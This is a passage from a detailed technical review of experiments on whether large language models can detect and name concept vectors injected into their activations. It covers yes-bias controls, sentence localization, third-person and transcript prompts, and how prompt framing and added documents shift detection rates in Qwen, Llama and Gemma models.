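| Whether the model remembers earlier conversations | 54.0% | 0.1% | Qwen yes, Llama no |

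Qwen's result on fruits may be related to "apple", which made up three quarters of the wrong names it gave for injected thoughts. The other exceptions are more informative. Injection shifted Llama's answers about snakes' eyelids, a fact that many people would have to look up, but not about penguins. When a model had answered yes without an injection, injection often removed the yes, which fits a loss of confidence better than a push toward yes. The evidence is thin because the researchers asked each question only once without an injection, and some of the lost yeses may be garbled replies. Like Lindsey's check, the control leaves open what injection does to a no that the model gives with little confidence.

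### Why the studies disagree

*Introspection Fine-Tuning* suggests that injection may bias small models toward yes, while large ones can withstand it. However, the scores in *Introspection or entropy?* don't follow size. The highest belongs to a model with 1.7 billion parameters and one of the lowest to a model with 32 billion. Results for a single model also depend heavily on the details of the test. Llama-3.1-405B detected nothing in the 400 trials of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, but that replication tested only two concepts, used weights stored at reduced precision, and required the model to name the concept correctly as well as say yes. It also injected at layer 70 or later, and at layer 70 Lederman and Mahowald got a yes from the same model on only 4.3% of trials.

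The choice of questions probably matters more. Lederman and Mahowald asked their 20 questions with no introduction, while *Introspection or entropy?* first told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind. This introduction may make the model more likely to agree to strange things when something disturbs it. Lederman and Mahowald got many more yeses under injection when they introduced absurd questions in a similar way. A fair control question would have the same introduction as the detection question and the same L without an injection. None of these studies matched their questions this way.

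Counting answers instead of reading logits could hide a bias toward yes, as in the flat Earth example, and such a bias could reconcile the studies. But Lederman and Mahowald also looked inside the models with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's output, to see which answer the model favored at that point. On the factual questions, injection mostly left the ratio of yes to no unchanged or lowered it. On the detection question, the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value, even on trials where the model went on to say no. A hidden push toward yes on every question should have raised both ratios. Some injections did modestly raise the ratio on the factual questions in later layers, which are closer to the answer, so a small bias remains possible.

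Vogel, who had found signs of introspection in a smaller Qwen model, offered another explanation in a comment on *Introspection or entropy?* The post's injections were still active at the token where the researcher measured the logits, which adds noise to the measurement. Vogel's own experiments switch the vector off before the question. This noise is a good reason to distrust the size of the shifts in the post, but it can't explain the disagreement by itself, because Lederman and Mahowald normally left the vector on too.

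The results can also differ from one concept to the next. A commenter replying to *Introspection or confusion?* repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 and found that some vectors shifted the answers to both questions together and others didn't. In the 27B model, a vector for "logic" pushed the model toward yes on the detection question but left its tendency to say yes on the control question below baseline. A vector for "confusion" shifted both together. Averaging over concepts could therefore hide a real effect for some of them.

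Together, the controls show that a general bias toward yes is enough to explain Llama-3.1-8B's answers but is a poor explanation for those of the two large models. They don't rule out a narrower bias in the large models toward agreeing with claims about injected thoughts.

### Tasks that a uniform bias cannot pass

A bias toward yes can't help a model in sentence localization, because yes isn't one of the options. The model reads five or ten numbered everyday sentences while the experimenter adds a vector to the tokens of one of them. The experimenter starts the model's reply with "The sentence with the injected thought is SENTENCE" and takes the number with the highest logit as the answer. A disturbance that raises every number's logit by the same amount doesn't change which number is highest.

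The experimenter then repeats the trial with the same sentences, applying the vector to each in turn. A model that always answers "3" is right once per round, so with ten sentences it scores 10%. Moving the vector also cancels any preference the model has for particular sentences, and any tendency of a vector to push the model toward a particular number.

In a strength comparison, the experimenter injects the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asks the model which sentence has the stronger injection. The experimenter then swaps the strengths, so a model that always picks the first sentence scores 50%.

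The swap fixes a serious problem in the original strength test from Hahami and colleagues, which asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate a single injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The highest reported accuracy, 70%, comes from trials at one fixed strength, 9, where the right answer was always "moderate". A model that called every injection moderate would have scored 100% on those trials. Across all settings, Llama scored 18.3%, which is worse than guessing.

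The March revision reports that, on the new tasks, the same model identified which of ten sentences had the injection up to 88% of the time and identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It succeeded only when the injection was in the first few layers. When the injection was at layers 11 to 20, its accuracy at locating the sentence fell to chance or below.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning* ran both tasks on more models and then trained three Llama models to do better. The training examples were localization trials that used concept vectors at randomly chosen layers, with the correct number as the target. The averages in the table cover all the layers and strengths the researchers tried.

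| Model | Localization, average (chance 10%) | Localization, best setting | Strength comparison, average (chance 50%) | Strength comparison, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama-1B, trained | 60.6% | 100% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3B, trained | 34.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |
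| Llama-8B, trained | 28.3% | 100% | 48.1% | 100% |

Before training, the 3B and 8B models solved both tasks perfectly at their best combinations of layer and strength, but averaged over all combinations they did little better than chance, or worse. These small models could therefore locate injections at some layers and strengths, but not at most. The best scores also depend on the protocol, since the paper elsewhere reports peaks of about 65% and 88% for these two models on a localization test where chance is 20%.

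The strength averages below 50% are puzzling. Because of the swap, a model that ignored the injections would score 50% regardless of any bias in its answers. To score 30%, Llama-1B would have to choose the more weakly injected sentence most of the time, perhaps because a very strong injection spoils a sentence so badly that the model avoids it. The model would then be sensitive to the injection but give the wrong answer. A scoring fault is also possible. An appendix reports exactly 10.0% on both tasks for three of the trained 8B models, although a constant answer would score 50% on one of the tasks.

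The researchers say that the training carried over to strength comparison, which the models had not practised. Llama-1B's best average was 52.2%, from a variant that also learned to name the concept. This is a large gain over 30.2%, but only brings the model up to chance. Its scores at the best setting support the claim better, rising from 49.9% to 100%. On localization, training on random vectors gave an average of only 14.9%, against 60.6% for training on concept vectors, so the 1B model seems to have learned something specific to concept vectors.

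### Cues that could still solve these tasks

Neither task has control trials. The prompt says there is an injection, and there always is one. A model can therefore score 100% and still report an injected thought whenever there is none. The tasks measure whether information about an injection's location or size reaches the answer. Finding out whether the model can tell if there was an injection still requires a yes-or-no test.

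Tests that ask the model to find the injected sentence also don't exclude generic anomaly detection, because the model only has to pick the sentence that stands out. Hahami and colleagues studied the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B by injecting at layer 2 and measuring changes in attention. In layer 3, each of the 32 heads increased its attention most to the injected sentence on every trial. Accuracy measured with the logit lens rose gradually, from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20, with five sentences to choose from. They conclude that the model finds the injection with the same general machinery it uses to process ordinary text, and they suggest that later injections fail because too few layers remain to process them. Later injections were probably also weaker in relative terms, since the researchers used the same strengths at every layer.

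If the mechanism is general, models should also choose a sentence that is odd for an ordinary reason. Informal tests on Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B suggest that they do. When one sentence contained typos and nothing had been injected, both models always chose that sentence as the one with the injected thought. They also usually chose a sentence in French or in capital letters. When one sentence contained typos and a vector was injected into another, Qwen usually chose the one with typos, even when the prompt warned of a decoy.

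The vector's meaning can also be a cue. Some of the vectors in these informal tests pointed from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal". Qwen picked the injected sentence about 90% of the time, both when asked which sentence contained an injected thought and when asked which was the most abstract. When asked which sentence it preferred, it chose the injected one less often than chance, so the vector doesn't make the model pick that sentence for every question. But a model that reads the injected sentence as unusually abstract could sensibly guess that it contains the injected thought, without knowing anything about its activations.

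## Asking about another model, and why the authors withdrew their first reading

The question of whether snakes have eyelids usually comes without the story about a researcher who injects thoughts, so it differs from the detection question in more than its subject. Lederman and Mahowald therefore also tried control questions that keep the story. In one, they altered a model's activations and asked it whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they drew a strong conclusion from the answers. They withdrew it in a later version, after further experiments showed that the prompt about the model itself and the prompt about the other model had differed in more than which model they asked about.

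### What the two models reported

The study repeats Lindsey's test on a much larger scale. It uses 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 plus 771 other common nouns, and its main results come from 61,575 injection trials with Qwen3-235B and 26,272 with Llama-3.1-405B. Averaged over injection strengths, detection peaked at layer 30 in both models, at 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama.

Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, and zero in 50 with up to 5.8%. This uncertainty hardly matters at layer 30, where even a false alarm rate of 9.5% would leave Qwen with a d′ of 0.10 + 1.31 = 1.41. It matters more at the weakest layers, where Qwen reported 3.6% of injections (layer 80) and Llama 4.3% (layer 70). The paper shows that detection rates were above zero across layers, but with so few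 control trials it can't show that they exceeded the false alarm rate at the weakest ones.

The rates also leave out replies that the grading model judged garbled, off topic or hallucinated. Strong injections in late layers made many replies unusable, so the rates there cover only the rest. For Llama, the researchers kept four of the nine strengths they had tried and dropped those with too little detection or too few coherent replies, which slightly favours the model.

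### A transcript of somebody else's conversation

The third-person prompt tells the steered model that it will see a conversation between a researcher and "another AI model", and that it must say whether it believes, based on that conversation, that the researcher injected a thought. The transcript is Lindsey's opening conversation. It stops right after the researcher asks about an injected thought, so the other model has said only "Ok."

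The transcript contains no evidence about whether the model in it received an injection. Half of the trials contain one, according to the transcript, so yes is a plausible guess. But the vector is added to the model reading the transcript, which gives that model no information about the other one. If the vector makes yes more likely, the increase must come from something other than evidence about the other model.

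At many layers, the steered models reported an injection in the other model as often as in themselves. The third-person rate rose toward the later layers, while the gap in favour of first-person reports was largest at layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald take the layers without a gap to show a bias toward yes that is specific to this kind of prompt. On their reading, the vector makes the model agree that something was injected, whichever model the question is about, but doesn't make it agree to everything.

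A model might still notice a real disturbance in itself and attribute it to the other model because that is the only model it was asked about. The matching rates show that a "yes" doesn't indicate whose activations changed, but they don't rule out that the model noticed a change.

The first version of the paper focused mainly on the layers with a large gap, and used them to argue against an explanation called probability matching. In this explanation, a model detects injections indirectly, from the text. A vector for "blood" makes the model expect talk of blood, so a prompt without any looks improbable, and the model infers that something is wrong. A model could make the same inference about a transcript as about its own conversation, so yes rates should be about equal in both cases. They weren't equal at these layers, and the first version concluded that the models had some direct access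 to their altered state.

A second experiment seemed to support this. The researchers replaced the model's "Ok." reply to the explanation of the experiment with the concept word, such as "Blood." Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect a thought in itself after this odd reply. But when they read the same reply in a transcript, Qwen judged on 58% of trials that the other model had received an injection, and Llama did so on 29%. Injecting the matching vector into Qwen lowered its rate to as little as 34%, perhaps because "Blood." no longer looks strange to a model steered toward blood. When the models judged themselves, combining the word with the matching injection raised detection. In the first version of the paper, the researchers took these opposite effects as a sign of two different mechanisms.

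### A gap that the format produced

The third-person prompt adds an introduction before the original conversation and a question after it, which lengthens the prompt from about 100 words to about 170. It also presents the conversation as a quotation inside a single message, instead of one the model takes part in. Either change might affect the answer, regardless of which model the question is about.

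To test this, Lederman and Mahowald still had the model read about a conversation, but now it was "a conversation between a researcher and yourself", and they asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into it. In a second wording, they asked what the model believed about this, and in a third, they asked it to answer "based on your current internals". If the high first-person rates depended on the model being asked about itself, these prompts should have restored them. At the early layers, Qwen's yes rates stayed about as low as when it was asked about another model.

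The researchers also tried the reverse, a third-person question in a short live conversation. The prompt addresses two models, "you, Qwen, and you, Chat". In it, a researcher claims to inject thoughts into Chat only, Chat replies "Ok.", and Qwen has to say whether it detects an injected thought in Chat. Qwen said yes far more often than with the long transcript, though in many cases significantly less often than when the short prompt asked about Qwen itself.

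Together the prompts fill in a two-by-two table of Qwen's yes rates for injections at early layers:

| | Question about the model itself | Question about another model |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversation, 100 to 110 words | High | Much higher than with a transcript, but often below the rate for itself |
| Quoted transcript, about 170 words | Low | Low |

The first version compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, so the subject and the format changed together. The bottom row offers the closest comparison, because two of its prompts differ in little more than "yourself" and "another AI model". The first-person advantage is gone in that row. But both rates there are low, and if a format makes the model miss most injections, a real difference between the two questions is hard to detect.

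The top row has more room for a gap, and it shows one. Lederman and Mahowald say this supports their original verdict, but they are less confident in it because the result depends on small changes to the prompt and the roles are unfamiliar. Their caution seems right, since Chat speaks under a role label that doesn't normally occur in Qwen's conversations, and the comparison covers only one model at one injection strength. The question is also somewhat unfair. Qwen has just been told that only Chat receives injections, so even if it detects something odd in its own state, it has a decent reason to say no.

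The paper attributes the low rates to prompt length. I think this is one of several possible explanations, and the evidence doesn't favour it over the others. The retrospective prompts are longer, but they also quote the conversation instead of holding it live. Adding 70 words of neutral text to the live conversation would separate the effects of length and quotation.

Other results suggest that a change of format can alter a model's reports for reasons unrelated to its access to itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B in several dialogue formats. Swapping the user and assistant roles, or removing them, lowered detection but produced no false alarms. When the researchers recast the test in the third person, as an exchange between Alice, a researcher, and Bob, an AI, Gemma began to confabulate, whereas Qwen reported less in a third-person format.

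A control prompt should therefore match the test prompt in length, number of turns, the tense of the question, who speaks, and everything else except the feature under test. If a perfect match is impossible, the experimenter can at least run all four cells, as the later version nearly does. The priming contrast between "Blood." in the first person and "Blood." in a transcript needs the same treatment, because it also compares a live conversation with a quotation.

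The withdrawal also affects the paper's later experiments. Lederman and Mahowald ran several of them at layers and strengths where the third-person yes rate was low, to avoid settings where a bias toward yes might explain the reports. If the transcript format itself lowered that rate, a low rate doesn't guarantee that a setting is free of bias.

### Hands and a cow

The later version relies more on questions that keep the story about the researcher but concern something that plainly didn't happen, such as whether the researcher has given the model visual experience, the feeling of having hands, or the ability to see the researcher's face. The strangest question is whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. When nothing was injected into Qwen, it always answered no to this question.

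At layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands on 29% of trials, and it said yes to the cow question on 16.3% of coherent trials. On plain questions that Qwen had answered correctly without an injection, the average rate was below 2% over a wide range of layers and strengths. The story about injected thoughts evidently makes the model much easier to push toward yes. Still, at the layers the researchers selected, Qwen made each false claim less often than it reported injected thoughts, which it did at a rate of 30% to 60% in the comparison with the cow. The researchers conclude that Qwen does detect injected thoughts at those layers, and that the bias toward yes doesn't fully explain its reports.

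The detection rate minus 16 or 29 points isn't a reliable measure of introspection. As in the flat Earth example, the same push produces fewer yeses when the no is firmer, and a no about a cow is probably firmer than a no about an injected thought. The bias in the detection question could therefore be larger than 16 points.

The hands question has the opposite problem, because some of its yeses may come from the model detecting something real. The model is in an unusual state, and the prompt's only description of what is unusual is that the model may have received a new feeling. A generic anomaly detector would produce yeses here for the same reason it produces them for injected thoughts. Nothing in Qwen's own state bears on what goes on in a cow, which might be why the cow question gets a lower rate of yeses. The cow question is therefore a cleaner measure of the model's tendency to agree,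 while the hands question also measures whatever the model can notice without knowing what it is.

The cow control also casts doubt on the choice of layers. Its yes rate peaked at layer 30, where detection also peaked, and declined at later layers, whereas the transcript control had suggested that the later layers were the biased ones. We would expect this conflict if the transcript format had suppressed yes answers of every kind at early layers.

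### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that whatever makes a model answer "yes" carries no information about the concept. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual and then names a concept. Ordinary steering sometimes leads it to name the right one, and otherwise it names a default.

Qwen's default guess is "apple". Of 4,733 replies that reported an injection and named the wrong concept, 3,542 (74.8%) named "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, "apple" often made up more than 85% of the wrong guesses. Even without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when prompted with "Name a word", but only 2.4% when prompted with "Pick a random word".

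Llama's results are harder to explain. "Apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, but when Llama has to name a word, "apple" has a probability of only about 0.01%, and "Cloud" is the most likely answer. A simple habit of saying "apple" therefore can't fully explain Llama's wrong guesses. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses lean toward concrete and pleasant nouns, and Llama's guesses as a whole show the same tendency.

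A model with partial access to the concept should produce near misses, such as "river" for "oceans", but the wrong guesses look like defaults. The scoring weakens this argument, because the grader was told to be very lenient and to count anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as correct, such as "animal" for "deer". Near misses were therefore counted as correct, and only unrelated guesses were counted as wrong. A better test would measure how close every guess is to the injected concept. Even so, the large number of "apple" guesses is hard to reconcile with a model that usually has partial access to the concept.

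The next piece of evidence comes from priming, the experiment with the concept word in place of "Ok." Here are the largest increases it produced in the first person:

| Injection trials | Reply was "Ok." | Reply was the concept word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen says yes (layer 75) | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen names the concept (layer 35) | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama says yes (layer 40) | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama names the concept (layer 40) | 8.1% | 17.4% |

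At every layer, priming added more correct names than detections. In Llama at layer 40, the share of yes answers that came with the right name rose from 28% to 48%. Once a model has decided that something is wrong, it can take the name from an out-of-place word in its own reply, such as "Bread." This shows that models can get the name from the text, but priming provides little evidence about whether they also get it from the activations when the text doesn't help.

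Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt barely changed Qwen's detection rate, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle and later layers. Correct naming had also been most frequent in those layers, peaking at 13.9% at layer 70, whereas detection peaked at layer 30. Qwen apparently already has the information it needs to answer yes when its reply begins, but naming the concept often depends on the injection continuing during the reply.

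The position of the name in the reply fits this account. At four early layers and two strengths, the researchers ran four more trials for every concept and counted how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. Over 40 words of steered text, a model has plenty of opportunity to drift toward the concept or infer it from its own sentences. Correct naming was also inconsistent, with only nine of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength producing the right name on every repetition.

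### One weak signal or two mechanisms

These results mostly show that naming can change a lot while detection changes little. A single mechanism could explain this, because a weak signal might be enough for the model to report that something is there but not to name it. Similarly, someone who hears a faint voice through a wall can tell that somebody spoke without making out the word. A hint about the topic would help them identify the word much more than it would help them notice the voice, even though both judgements depend on the same sound.

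If detection and naming both relied on a single weak signal, naming should fail first, so an intervention that removes detection but spares naming would count against that explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports one in Gemma3-27B. When the researchers reset the most important components behind the model's default "no" to their values from control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same reset lowered the naming rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%, measured with a prefill that claimed a detection.

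The best layer for an injection also differs between detection and naming in Gemma. Detection peaks for injections in the middle layers, while naming under the prefill keeps improving toward the late layers. The researchers conclude that the two rely on largely distinct mechanisms that overlap weakly. With the Qwen results, this makes a good case for a split between detection and naming, though each half of the evidence comes from a different model. Zou and colleagues found a related division between gate heads and router heads.

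"Content-agnostic" is a slightly misleading term for the detection half, because detection depends heavily on the concept. Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments". Some of the components that respond first to an injection are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to much more general features of text. All of them suppress the same few components, which produce the default "no". Most of the information about the concept is lost by the end of this pathway, leaving mainly a signal that something happened.

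### Reading a concept back out of the model

The split matters for any study that treats a recovered concept as a sign of introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, switched the vector off, and later asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine. It did so well above chance. Lederman and Mahowald object that this design doesn't clearly show whether the concept became more probable because the model recognised what was injected or because the steering made the concept more prominent.

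Removing the vector before the question doesn't answer the objection, because the vector's effects remain in the activations of the earlier text. If a conversation had really been about bread and the user then asked for the best match on a list, the model would pick "bread" because bread was prominent in what it had processed. Nobody would call this introspection, and an injection can leave much the same effects in the activations.

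Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They point out that the model answers with a digit and that the order of the list changes, so a simple tendency to say "bread" can't produce the right answer, though a representation of bread that lingers in the earlier activations can. They claim only that the model's reports of interventions depend on the concept, not that it monitors its own states in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind.

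They also found that, across 24 versions of the prompt, those that made the 32-billion-parameter model more sensitive to injections tended to make the concept easier to recover (correlation 0.68), and they suggest that both tasks may draw on a common capacity. In two larger models the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, neither of them significant. Even in the smaller model, the concept was easiest to recover under a prompt where detection was at chance. So a model can hold a good deal of information about an injected concept even when its yes-or-no answers about whether there was an injection are no better than chance.

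Testing this objection requires a comparison with steering alone, like the baseline in *Did I See It or Think It?*. Gemma-3-27B beat that baseline, but the three Qwen models did not. Perhaps names carry more information in Gemma than in the Qwen family, which supplied most of the evidence for content-agnostic detection. A tighter version of this check would inject the concept, show the same list of nine concepts, and ask which word fits the conversation best, without mentioning injected thoughts. If the model did equally well, then asking about injection would not have helped it recover the concept.

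## How the wording of the prompt changes detection

Changing the format made Qwen3-235B report injected thoughts less often, whichever model the question was about. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the text around the question matters just as much in a smaller Qwen model. Its chance of answering yes on an injection trial was 0.3% under one prompt and 39.9% when they added a page of text about introspection.

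### Removing the injection before the question

When a language model reads a text, it stores some of its results for every token at every layer. Attention heads at later tokens read from this store, which engineers call the KV cache. Nothing else carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The protocol that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use alters the cache for the first exchange of a conversation and leaves everything after it alone:

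1. The researchers write both sides of the first exchange. The user explains the experiment, and the model's reply is a fixed pair of brackets, "{ }".
2. They add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 while it reads this exchange, and keep the resulting cache.
3. They switch the vector off.
4. The user asks about an injection. The researchers start the model's reply with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next token is "yes".

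The injection ends before the model reads the question, so the model can't be responding to ongoing steering. It also can't infer the injection from its own steered writing, because it hasn't written anything yet. Its answer has to depend on traces in the cache, though these may be only a lingering representation of the concept. In contrast, Lindsey's injections continued through the reply, and even when Lederman and Mahowald stopped theirs early, the vector was still active during the question.

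The researchers measured the probability of a yes because counting answers would miss small effects. *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a summary for a general audience by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, points out that measuring probabilities picks up changes of tenths of a percentage point. Without the added page, the chance of a yes was 0.2% on control trials and 0.3% on injection trials. An experimenter who counted sampled answers would need about 39,000 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

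### Four descriptions and six documents

The 24 prompts combine four framings, which describe the intervention, with six background documents. The injection itself is the same under all of them.

| Framing | What the researchers tell the model | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target | They inject concepts into its activations | Whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message |
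| Incorrect target | They finetuned its weights to make a concept more prominent | Whether it detects finetuning that favours a concept |
| Vague | They make a concept more salient, by a method they won't reveal | Whether some concept seems particularly salient right now |
| Poetic | Concepts can echo and linger | Whether anything is echoing |

The incorrect target shows whether the model needs a true account of the mechanism. The other two framings don't mention the mechanism, but they also change the question, so they are harder to compare with the first.

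| Document | Content | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing added | Baseline |
| Pro-introspection | How later tokens can read earlier activations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper | The effect under study |
| Filler | Lorem ipsum with the same number of tokens | Length from meaning |
| Poetic | Musings on salience and attention | Evocative language from facts about language models |
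| Positive off-topic | Encouragement to grow vegetables on a balcony | An encouraging tone from the subject |
| Human introspection | The history of introspection in psychology | The subject from claims about AI |

The gardening text is a particularly careful control. The pro-introspection document opens by telling the model that it may have heard it can't introspect and that this is incorrect, and the gardening text opens with a similar correction about balcony vegetables. If an encouraging tone were enough to make the model agree to things, the gardening text should have the same effect.

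In the correct-target framing, the model is told that half of the trials are controls, but the first message then ends with "A concept has been injected into this message", even on control trials. Although this sentence gives the model the answer "yes", without a document the model assigns yes a probability of only 0.2% when there is no injection. Both kinds of trial contain the sentence, so it can't explain a difference between them. But it is false on control trials, so those trials measure false alarms after a false statement from the user, which is a harsher test than Lindsey's.

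### What the document adds

Under the correct-target framing, the pro-introspection document raised the chance of a yes on injection trials from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Treating these as hit and false alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.1 without the document and

$$z(0.399) - z(0.008) = -0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15$$

with it. So the document did more than make the model readier to say yes. The 39.9% is an average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, and for some concepts "no" remained the likelier answer.

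The protocol began in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post by the first author, vgel, which reports exact figures for single concepts. These figures make it possible to separate the effect of the document's meaning from that of its length. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the rise in L, the logit for yes minus the logit for no.

| Prompt | Yes, no injection | Yes, "cat" injected | Rise in L |
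|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% | 0.52% | 1.3 |
| Pro-introspection document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same document, false location | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 5.4 |

vgel concludes from the 4.2% that length alone doesn't explain the document's effect. That is right about the share of yeses. But the injection raised L by at least as much with the filler as with the document. The main difference is where L started: at −8.5 with the filler and −4.9 with the document. If the filler's push of 5.4 had started from −4.9, the chance of a yes would have been 63%. The d′ scale gives the meaning of the document more credit, with 0.4 for no document, 1.8 for the filler and 2.5 for the document. On either scale, most of the gain comes with text that means nothing.

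These figures cover only one concept, but other results from the grid are consistent with them. Under the vague framing, adding filler raised accuracy from 68% to 84%, the highest figure for that framing. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy under the correct-target framing was 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with any of the five documents, including the one on gardening. Singh and colleagues' prompts contained no such text, which may be why they got almost no reports of injections from the same model.

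Length most likely affects detection because the document is in the first message, where the vector is active. A longer message gives the vector several hundred more tokens to alter, and the model more altered tokens to read later. Alternatively, a longer context might help for some unrelated reason. Adding the document can't separate these explanations, because it adds both context and injected tokens. Keeping the document but switching the vector off while the model reads it would separate them.

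### What an accuracy of 84% can show

The paper summarizes most conditions by balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of control trials on which the model correctly says no. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H + 1 - F\bigr) = 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}(H - F)$$

An accuracy of 84% therefore means that injection raised the chance of a yes by 68 percentage points. This helps test whether injection merely makes the model less sure of itself. A loss of confidence can pull a firm no toward an even split but not beyond it, so it can raise the chance of a yes by at most 50 points and accuracy to at most 75%. With the pro-introspection document, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 70% under the correct-target framing, which a loss of confidence could explain. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6%, which is above the 75% limit.

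The 84% result also passes this test, but the vague question is a poor measure of introspection. If an injection makes "bread" prominent in the model's processing, the model can truthfully say that a concept is salient without noticing any intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The model would presumably give the same answer if a user had spent the whole first message talking about bread. The researchers did not run a prompt-manipulation trial of this kind for this condition, and they did not test whether the model can tell injections from changes to the input.

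They offer two guesses about why the vague framing does better than the correct one, which reached 42% to 70% depending on the document. The model may have learned to deny having internal states, a habit the next section discusses. Or asking what seems prominent now may suit the model's ordinary processing better than asking what somebody did to its activations.

### A false description works about as well as a true one

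In the 32-billion-parameter model, the incorrect-target framing gave about the same accuracy as the correct one. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best result, 96.6%, came from combining the false story about finetuning with the poetic document. So the model will confirm an intervention that didn't happen if a different one did. An earlier version of the paper inferred that the model can't determine exactly what the intervention was.

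This is a fair reading, but even a model with excellent access to its activations might be unable to tell whether it had been finetuned or a vector had been used. Finetuning toward a concept would also change the activations that go into the cache, possibly in much the same way as a vector does. Since each prompt mentions only one kind of intervention, "yes" may be the most accurate answer available to a model that has noticed something. A direct test would describe both interventions in one question and use each on different trials.

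Telling the model a false location reduced detection more in the blog post than telling it a false mechanism did in the paper. When vgel told the model that the concept was only between the brackets of its reply, instead of throughout the first exchange, the chance of a yes for "cat" fell from 53% to 22%. The injection also moved L less than half as far. Perhaps the model relied mainly on evidence from the place the prompt named, a pair of brackets with a space between them. The stated location was partly correct, because the vector was active there too. This result is also for one concept and one wording.

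### Questions the model is unsure about

The control questions improve on those in most of the other studies in one respect, because they follow the same introduction, under the same injection, as the detection question. On questions with firm answers, such as whether humans need oxygen, the probability of a yes shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points under the correct-target framing. But a small change in probability can be a much larger change in L, as in the flat Earth example. In the blog post, injecting "cat" raised the average probability of a yes on questions whose answer is no from 0.001% to 0.005%. That is a rise in L of about 1.6, or at most about 2.4 allowing for rounding, compared with 5.0 on the detection question. A general push toward yes is therefore much too small to explain the full rise on the detection question.

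The paper adds a category that Lindsey's check lacked, four "confusing" questions whose correct answer is no but which the model often gets wrong:

- Do most spiders have six legs?
- Is the Great Wall of China visible from the moon?
- Do snakes have eyelids?
- Can the model remember earlier conversations?

The chance of a yes on the confusing questions shifted by up to 25.8 points under the correct-target framing. With several of the documents, it shifted by more than the chance of a yes on the detection question. In those conditions, a shift on the detection question is no evidence that the model noticed an injection, because it could come from the same disturbance that shifted the other answers. With the pro-introspection document, the detection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than the confusing questions did in any of these conditions. But subtracting one shift from the other wouldn't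 give the share due to introspection, since the two kinds of question start from different values of L. The comparison also uses only four confusing questions.

One of vgel's experiments shows how much the uncertain questions matter. Researchers had earlier found that finetuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. vgel built a vector for the difference between such a model and the original. In another version of the test, the finetuned model read the first exchange and the original model then answered the question. With the pro-introspection document, the chance of a yes rose from 0.8% to 5.3% with the vector and to 6.0% with the finetuned model. It hardly changed for questions whose answer is plainly no, and vgel concluded in the blog post that models can detect these interventions.

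The paper repeated the experiment with six questions that have no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On average, answers to these questions moved by 16.6 points for the vector and 11.9 for the finetuned model, while answers to the introspection questions moved by only 2.0 and 0.8. The intervention had passed a check that used questions with settled answers, but it failed this one, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret the result as detection.

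### The same document in a different model

In Llama-3.3-70B, the pro-introspection document did the opposite of what it did in Qwen. Under the correct-target framing, accuracy was 75.2% without a document and 37.9% with it. The document made Llama say yes on 97% of control trials, so it correctly said no on only 3%. The accuracy then implies a hit rate of

$$H = 2 \times 37.9\% - 3\% \approx 73\%$$

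and a d′ of 0.61 − 1.88 = −1.27. Injection still changed Llama's answer considerably, but it made a yes less likely.

OLMo showed the same pattern after supervised fine-tuning, and in both models the injection may simply have pulled the answer away from the default. Without the document, injection raised Llama's chance of answering yes by 50.5 percentage points, which is about the most that a loss of confidence could produce. So neither figure for Llama is good evidence that "yes" means "I noticed something". A researcher who had tried only the prompt without the document would have had no reason to suspect this.

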